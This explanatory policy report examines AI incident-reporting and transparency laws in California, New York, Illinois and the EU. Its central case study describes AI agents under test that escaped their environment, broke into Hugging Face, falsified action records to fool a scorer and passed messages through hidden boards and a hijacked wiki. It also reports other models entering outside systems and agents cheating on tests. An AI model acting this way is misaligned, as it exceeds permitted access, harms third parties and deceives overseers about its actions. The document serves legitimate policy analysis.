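The number of harmful responses rose by about two-thirds, but the rate per conversation fell by 44%. These rough estimates assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. They also apply error rates that OpenAI measured on challenging conversations to all conversations about self-harm, so the totals may be too high. Mengesha and colleagues estimate only a 59% probability that exposure rose while the rate of harm fell.

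Adjusting failure counts for use helps show whether safeguards are improving, but a falling failure rate is less reassuring when one failure could be catastrophic. If use triples while the chance of disaster per use falls by 44%, the total risk still rises by about two-thirds.

The method also works poorly for deliberate attacks, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks often go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues applied it to cyberattacks and deepfake scams and couldn't classify the trend in either. More accurate statistics would therefore reveal little about some of the most direct ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

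### Sharing near misses

Better reports could fill part of this gap. Qiao and colleagues propose common reporting forms, sharing information about near misses, and rules about which details should stay confidential. They also want countries to hold joint emergency exercises and use what they learn to improve their safeguards.

Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026, and found that only around a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. That figure may be too high, because a country could qualify with an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a record of handling actual incidents, even if none of these covered near misses. The assessment could also have missed arrangements that governments don't publicise, which would make the figure too low.

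According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI does not yet have a widely adopted system for collecting near misses, unlike other high-risk fields. Automated monitoring would not be enough by itself, because in a study they cite of generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A near-miss system therefore needs employees who are willing to report problems, and aviation's protections for people who admit mistakes are a sensible model.

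Confidentiality would be harder in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies build frontier models, so an account of an unusual failure could identify the company even without naming it. A detailed description of how someone got past a safeguard could also help attackers before other developers had fixed the same weakness. An independent body could keep the full reports confidential, warn affected developers privately, and publish the general lesson once they had fixed the weakness.

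## Did reporting laws catch the 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI models under internal test at OpenAI gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody was hurt, but a reporting system for frontier AI ought to collect near misses like this one. California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that define a reportable incident the same way. The public found out because Hugging Face noticed the attack and OpenAI chose to explain it.

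### A week before OpenAI noticed

OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking and had switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never intended to release. They ran as agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task on their own.

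The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to join the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were the attackers and said so publicly on 21 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

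Reporting deadlines usually run from the day a company discovers an incident. So even a perfectly drafted reporting law would have produced no report during the week when OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied the definition to the attack a few days after OpenAI's disclosure.

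| What happens | What else the laws require | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Resulting harm, on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage | No |
| A developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
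| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The deception happens outside a test designed to produce it, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear |

The first three kinds of incident require actual harm, so the attack doesn't qualify as any of them. Loss of control comes closest, and the attack might have qualified under an earlier draft of SB 53. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that legislators added the requirement of death or bodily injury in late amendments.

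The fourth kind requires no injury, but the attack has to meet every part of the definition. In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Wijk and colleagues investigated and reported in August that some had. About 7% of the agents' records they examined contained falsified actions, although the falsifications they saw were small tests.

Whenever the agents' reasoning revealed a purpose, they were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. A company could argue that a scorer only grades answers and is not part of its "controls or monitoring". But staff also rely on such records to see what agents did, so a false record could mislead them whatever the agent's purpose.

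SB 53's exception for tests covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably falls outside the exception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception too broadly when it reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

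They consider the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. The attack caused limited financial harm, and most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible damage to some extent. But the agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which SB 53 lists as routes to catastrophe. The damage was also small partly because of what they attacked. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot".

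A developer must answer these questions before it knows whether it has to report. Arnold and Llerena argue that this is backwards, because reports are supposed to provide the information needed to answer the questions. The dates support their objection. If the attack had qualified, California's 15-day deadline would have passed on 4 August, 22 days before the investigators published their evidence of falsified records.

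### California's answer

Companies send SB 53 reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson later defended the law's narrow scope, saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

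That principle is sensible, because the theft of an AI company's payroll records, for example, reveals nothing about frontier models. But it fits this case poorly, because the AI company's models carried out the attack.

OpenAI took no position on the law at the hearing. Its representative, John Lindsay, said he could not give "a categorical legal or policy classification" while the investigation continued, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said SB 53 seemed to leave "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack that caused less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

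Even a mandatory report could have been very short, because *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The report would also have been exempt from California's public-records law, so the public would have had to wait for an annual summary of anonymised, combined information, which the state must produce from January 2027.

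New York and Illinois set a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In Illinois, the 72 hours start once a developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred. A company therefore can't wait until it is certain of the facts, but the rule doesn't change which events count as incidents, so a developer that is sure its model broke into another company may still not have to report it.

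### Europe's wider definition

The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which Article 3(49) defines more broadly. An incident counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

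A biased hiring decision could therefore qualify in Europe, while a $900 million cyberattack might not qualify in California. But Article 3(49) requires some harm, so it doesn't cover a near miss.

Legislators first wrote the definition of a serious incident for high-risk products, such as hiring software, whose providers report under Article 73. They later used it in Article 55 for the most advanced general-purpose models, whose providers must report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The two duties need different guidance, and the European Commission's draft guide to reporting serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers only Article 73. The Commission published a separate reporting form for general-purpose models in November 2025.

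The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, comes closer to covering the attack. It gives companies five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A company could therefore have to report a break-in even if nobody got hurt.

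Another obstacle, according to the same article, is that the duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the prototype that carried out most of the attack. The duties might still apply through GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU.

The Commission did hear about the attack. On 31 July an official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If that included the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI must have told it within about a day of identifying its agents, faster than any of these laws would have required. The official did not rule out more formal follow-up, but the Commission apparently never announced receiving a formal incident report on the attack or taking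 any enforcement action over it.

Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began two days later, on 2 August. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had 36 people.

In September the Commission confirmed that it had received a formal report from OpenAI on a different incident. OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki for two months in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another. The Commission would not disclose when OpenAI filed the report, so outsiders can't judge whether it met the "without undue delay" standard. The outside researchers who discovered the agents' activity, like those who first noticed the Hugging Face attack, had no duty to report to the AI Office.

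### What the outside investigators could examine

Because the laws didn't force OpenAI to disclose anything, outsiders depended on what it was willing to share. Three days after the company's first statement, Helen Toner of Georgetown University called on it to release "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

OpenAI then invited in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

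The full report, METR (2026), lists the seven questions that the investigators agreed with OpenAI. They could ask which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate;
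- events before 26 June or after 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July;
- whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face;
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how it arose in training.

The investigators also couldn't run the prototype themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

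A regulator deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume testing would need answers to most of the excluded questions. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Mission Local that the report was good but barely covered OpenAI's organisational failures, and that it was still unclear what the company had known and when. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation, which may reveal more.

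Even this limited access corrected the public account. OpenAI first described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Storing the answers more securely would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack.

OpenAI published that first statement a day after identifying its agents. A report filed within 72 hours could easily have contained the same mistake, so early reports need a follow-up. SB 53 allows developers to amend their reports when they learn more, but doesn't require them to.

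### Other companies' incidents

The disclosures also prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed about 141,000 records and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems without permission. At the August hearing, Anthropic's Kyla Guru said the models had not escaped from a closed environment. An outside contractor had mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although their instructions said they had no connection.

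Anthropic searched for and found its own problem because another company had described a similar one, which is how incident reporting is supposed to work. United's warning could have helped TWA's pilots in the same way in 1974.

Meta has also disclosed that its AI gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover any of these incidents. One of the models involved in Anthropic's case was also not a frontier model. The act encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents with less advanced models, so a broader definition of an incident would not have been enough to make reporting mandatory for that model.

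### When should a company have to report?

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report incidents before serious harm occurs. Companies would have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody got hurt. They could also have to report other events likely to change what officials believe about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. Deception would be enough to require a report, but a company would no longer have to establish it first. Arnold and Llerena also want an agency to be able to revise the list of reportable events, because events that are surprising now may become routine.

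Lower damage thresholds would help less if reporting laws exempt incidents that happen during testing. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the attack as a reason for the bill. It would require reports of events that cause at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and of some events that cause neither, including loss of control. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill would apply only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking part in a structured test, so the bill would probably exempt the attack.

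A broad reporting duty could bury important warnings under trivial ones. In May 2026 METR described 44 incidents at four companies in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A state office could read 44 reports, but METR has also found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and a duty to report every attempt could produce thousands. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treats sorting these reports as one of the main choices California faces in carrying out SB 53, along with ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

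A reporting law could limit the number of reports by basing its trigger on where a model acts. For example, it could require developers to report whenever a model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three cases, regardless of the models' motives or the amount of damage, but exclude ordinary cheating within a test. It might miss a model that escaped without breaking into another system. According to KQED, another OpenAI model got out of its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Legislators could add escapes as a second trigger, and neither trigger would require a company to decide what counts as deception.

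The burden also depends on what a report must contain. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a simple notice during an emergency and a full account later. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. For the most serious incidents, they want officials to have investigative powers, because nobody can list in advance every detail that will matter. Such powers would have allowed a regulator to pursue the questions that OpenAI excluded from the outside investigation. The burden would fall mainly on companies that had already had a serious failure.

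A stricter duty could still discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found its three cases because it chose to search old records, and a company that expected a penalty for each discovery might not search. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum requirements for risk assessments and let companies submit some information in anonymous, combined form. The Commission has taken a smaller step by clarifying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Aviation's protections for pilots who report their own mistakes go further.

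SB 53 allows California to pass the reports it receives to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't mention other AI developers. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report in California, Anthropic might never have known to check its own tests.

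## Does making developers publish their safety practices reduce risk?

OpenAI explained the Hugging Face attack after it happened, and largely decided for itself how to do so. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires the largest AI developers to publish beforehand how they intend to prevent a catastrophe, and then to follow those plans. The act's first year suggests that published plans give outsiders a standard to hold a company to, but that no one is responsible for checking whether the company meets it.

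### Readers who can act, and victims who can't

Companies already disclose a good deal about ordinary AI products. A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it does badly. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed model cards in 2019, gave an example card for smile-detecting software that broke down errors by age and gender. A camera maker could read the card and decide not to buy the software. Job applicants who are told that software will assess their application can object or apply elsewhere. California requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, which might help an author find out whether a company trained on copyrighted books.

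Openness also helps academics study commercial models and policymakers write rules for them, according to *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. But many of the benefits go to people who can act on what they read. Reading model cards would not protect someone from an epidemic that a model helped to start.

The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's frontier AI act to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves investors to judge them. The comparison shows a problem with relying on disclosure, because an investor who dislikes what a company discloses can sell the shares, but the public has no similar way to avoid the risk of a pandemic.

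Disclosure can still reduce catastrophic risk by giving other people information they can act on. Researchers and journalists can compare companies' precautions and embarrass the company with the weakest. A state can hold a company to promises that used to be voluntary, which is the central purpose of SB 53 according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Legislators can learn which precautions are practical before they require any. Publishing a plan reduces risk only if somebody uses it in one of these ways, or if the company takes more care because somebody might.

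### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which is defined as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by training in stages. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

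| Rule | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
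| Run an anonymous channel for staff concerns | No | Yes |
| Pay up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its models. The major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily. A typical one sets thresholds, such as the point at which a model could give real help to a would-be bioterrorist, and lists the precautions the company will take once a model gets there. SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects:

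- using national and international standards and industry best practice;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them;
- applying precautions based on the results;
- reviewing the results and precautions before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself;
- using outsiders to assess the risks and precautions;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
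- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure its own staff follow these procedures;
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. It can make a material change at any time, but has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

When a company releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must publish the model's intended uses, restrictions and similar facts. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must normally describe the kind of information they removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. Large developers also send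 the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

A company breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it did so in good faith and had reasonable grounds. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The maximum penalty, $1 million, is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion.

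Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $200 million of computing, the fine for a first violation could have reached $20 million. SB 1047 also required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, now calls the narrowing a mistake.

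### Employees who know better

Sometimes only employees know that a company's published account is false. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for speaking up, or from using contracts to silence them. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

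The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. A large developer must give people who use its anonymous channel monthly updates on what it is doing about their concern. It must also share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter, except for reports that accuse them personally. If an employee sues over a dismissal and shows that speaking up contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

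These protections are strong, but they cover only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learned that a company had faked a safety test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. The new protections also don't cover tips to journalists. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of whistleblowers' reports, which should give some idea of whether anyone uses the system.

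### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied most of this scheme. Dunne (2026), writing for a regulatory research centre at George Washington University, says the three laws appear to be coordinated. California's law focuses on transparency, New York's RAISE Act combines incident reporting with an oversight office, and Illinois's SB 315 adds audits.

From 2028, leading developers in Illinois must have an independent auditor check every year whether they follow their own frameworks. The framework requirement also takes effect in 2028, a year after the whistleblower rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your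 Work* (2026).

Some people who are usually wary of regulation support the shared approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. OpenAI has endorsed the three laws' common framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

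### How open companies are by choice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 questions about how they build their models, how the models work and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

The rise suggests that a public ranking can encourage disclosure. All eight companies the index scored in both 2023 and 2024 improved, by 19 points on average, though OpenAI gained only one point. The later fall is harder to interpret. The 2025 edition changed some questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so part of the drop may come from harder questions and less open newcomers.

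Scores vary widely between companies. In 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Those two disclosed nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, scored in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a very high one.

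The scores measure how much companies disclose, not how safe they are. A company can earn points for publishing its energy use but none for holding back a dangerous model. Because the scores predate SB 53's requirements, they are a good argument against leaving disclosure to the companies, but they can't be used to judge whether the law works.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of the law came in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework. This rating means OpenAI thought the model might make serious cyberattacks easier.

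The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group said a "high" rating required safeguards against the model misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

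OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and it had concluded that this model did not. It accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the model's safety report. But OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

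The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, so the public got no ruling on who was right.

Disclosure helped somewhat in this case. Within days of the release, a small outside group could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it said it had done, because both documents were public. But the dispute depended on how autonomous the model was, and most of the evidence for that was inside OpenAI. The July attack, in which other OpenAI models worked together without supervision, shows why autonomy matters, though it doesn't settle the dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex.

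### A weak plan, faithfully followed

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it until the company changes the plan.

The text largely supports this reading. A framework must describe how a company approaches each of the ten subjects, but the act sets no minimum for any of them. A company could set its danger threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, or promise only to "consider" extra safeguards. The 30-day rule also lets a company weaken its framework, release a model under the weaker version, and publish the change afterwards.

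The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute may encourage developers to write vaguer safety frameworks. OpenAI faced a complaint because its framework was specific enough for someone to argue that the company had broken it. Lawyers at other companies could reasonably conclude that their next framework should promise less.

Comparison between companies should limit this, because a weak framework looks worse beside a good one. But if the index is right that big companies are content to rank in the middle, comparison will put only modest pressure on them. A legislature could instead set minimum requirements, for example that every framework include tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons. Those requirements would need regular updating, which is AEI's reason for starting with transparency.

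### Nobody has to check

SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The act requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but no agency has to read developers' published safety frameworks or check that they are true.

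Illinois's audits should help with false claims, but they will do less about weak frameworks because they check a company only against its own promises. Two California laws from September 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, also create a state-recognised framework for AI audits (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). A newly proposed California bill, the Assure Act, would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

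A proven violation of SB 53 leads only to a fine, and the act's penalty section gives the attorney general no power to stop a release. Anthropic told Governor Newsom in October that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks, according to Leathley (2026) in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*.

### A reason not to look

Large developers must summarise the results of their risk assessments. This gives them a reason to test less, because an alarming result could attract journalists, regulators and lawsuits. Employers in New York City face a similar temptation with bias audits.

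SB 53 partly weakens the incentive to avoid tests that might produce bad results. Companies break the law if they skip a test promised in their framework, and they can leave sensitive details out of the public version. But they still decide how many tests to promise. Disclosure can also lead companies to look for problems, as when OpenAI's account of the July attack led Anthropic to check its own tests. Nobody knows which effect is larger among frontier developers. Requiring a basic set of tests would reduce the problem, because companies could no longer avoid bad results by skipping them.

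### Trust, but verify

SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach of the California report by Bommasani and colleagues. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check what the companies say, and the act's defenders don't claim that disclosure is enough without these checks.

In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues argue that requiring developers to publish their safety practices helps with an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for certainty leaves people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure produces evidence in the meantime. They call California's SB 53 a critical first step and want the state to build up its capacity to evaluate models and prepare for AI that fully automates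 AI research.

The report isn't neutral on the idea. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the California report that proposed "trust but verify". Another writer has since joined Anthropic, and a third now works at the state office that receives reports under SB 53.

Still, the argument fits what has happened so far. Without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had no promise to compare with OpenAI's conduct. But California passed a law in 2025 that trusts companies to follow their frameworks, and it is only now adding much of the verification. If the state stopped here, the law would affect catastrophic risk mainly by making companies fear exposure by an employee or a watchdog, and a company with a vague framework would have little to fear.

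California may go further than SB 53. Constantin notes that OpenAI opposed the bill before it became law but asked for a stronger version after the July attack. At an oversight hearing in October, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills once the legislature returns. Inspectors could start from the promises in companies' existing frameworks, but legislators would still have to decide which promises companies must make.

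## Can the EU AI Act's risk tiers cover frontier models?

The European Union also relies on safety plans that AI companies write, but it has a regulator that can question those plans and order changes. The European Commission's original proposal for the EU AI Act, in April 2021, did not include this arrangement. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use, which works badly for a frontier model because people can use it for almost anything.

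### Four levels of risk

The proposal for the AI Act borrowed heavily from EU safety rules for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Its four risk levels remain in the current law, which the European Commission summarises in *AI Act*.

| Level | Examples | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Banned |
| High | Software that sorts CVs, marks exams or scores loan applicants | Detailed safety requirements |
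| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be able to tell that AI is involved |
| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | No new duties |

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a surgical robot, or if it has a listed use, such as ranking job applicants. The company that sells the system must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

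Like most impact assessments, these duties are designed for systems with a known purpose, such as sorting CVs. A general-purpose model has no such purpose. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. Under the 2021 proposal, most duties would have fallen on those customers, who could not inspect the model's training data.

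Under the EU AI Act's original design, there might have been no responsible company if someone misused a model to cause a catastrophe, because no seller would have listed making nerve gas, for example, as a chatbot's intended use. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues add in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that the danger can arise earlier than that design assumed. A hiring tool is high-risk because of how an employer uses it, but the underlying model may already be dangerous during training if it develops the ability to deceive people or get around safety measures.

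### Two campaigns for the same change

In its 2021 comments on the proposed Act, the Future of Life Institute asked the EU to cover general-purpose AI. Governments at first moved the other way. A draft from Slovenia, which chaired their negotiations in late 2021, would have exempted general-purpose systems unless someone gave them a purpose that the Act regulated.

That exemption became much harder to defend after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published the brief that the Center for AI Safety later quoted. More than 50 researchers and organisations signed it, including Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on bias in face analysis and language models. They argued, without relying on any risk of extinction, that the law should apply while a company builds a model as well as when a customer uses it.

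The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the Act put duties on developers of every "foundation model", including a duty to reduce risks to rights, democracy and the environment. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected that they preferred codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The compromise of December 2023 requires all developers of general-purpose models to document their models and have a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open models. It imposes safety duties only on developers of the most capable models.

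It is hard to tell how much either campaign mattered, because ChatGPT had already made the gap obvious to legislators. The compromise gave the catastrophic-risk groups more of what they wanted than it gave the ethics researchers, who got rules that cover a wide range of models but impose only light duties on most of them.

### A threshold of 10^25 operations

The top tier covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

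We can estimate this number by multiplying the number of parameters a model uses for each piece of text by the number of pieces it trains on, then by six, because each parameter needs roughly six operations per piece. Parameters are the values a model adjusts during training. The table applies this estimate to two models from 2024.

| Model | Parameters used | Pieces of text | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
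| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

Llama was trained with almost four times as much compute as the Act's threshold, while DeepSeek-V3 used only a third of the threshold amount. The threshold would therefore have covered Llama but not DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek reported that its model beat Llama on most standard tests.

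The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between computing power and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. For example, models now improve by using more computing power on each question, and Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this in mathematics, software engineering and science. But Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, counts only computing that improves a model before deployment, such as training and fine-tuning.

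The recital calls computing power "one of the relevant approximations" of capability, and the Act has two ways to correct mistakes. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. It considers the model's size, test results and autonomy, among other things, and presumes a large market impact if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access. Kierans and colleagues complain that most of these criteria don't make clear when the Commission would act. A company can also argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

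The Commission must also update the threshold when necessary, but it was still 10^25 floating-point operations in July 2026. Raising it would exclude older models that no longer look exceptional, while lowering it would cover efficient new models along with many harmless ones.

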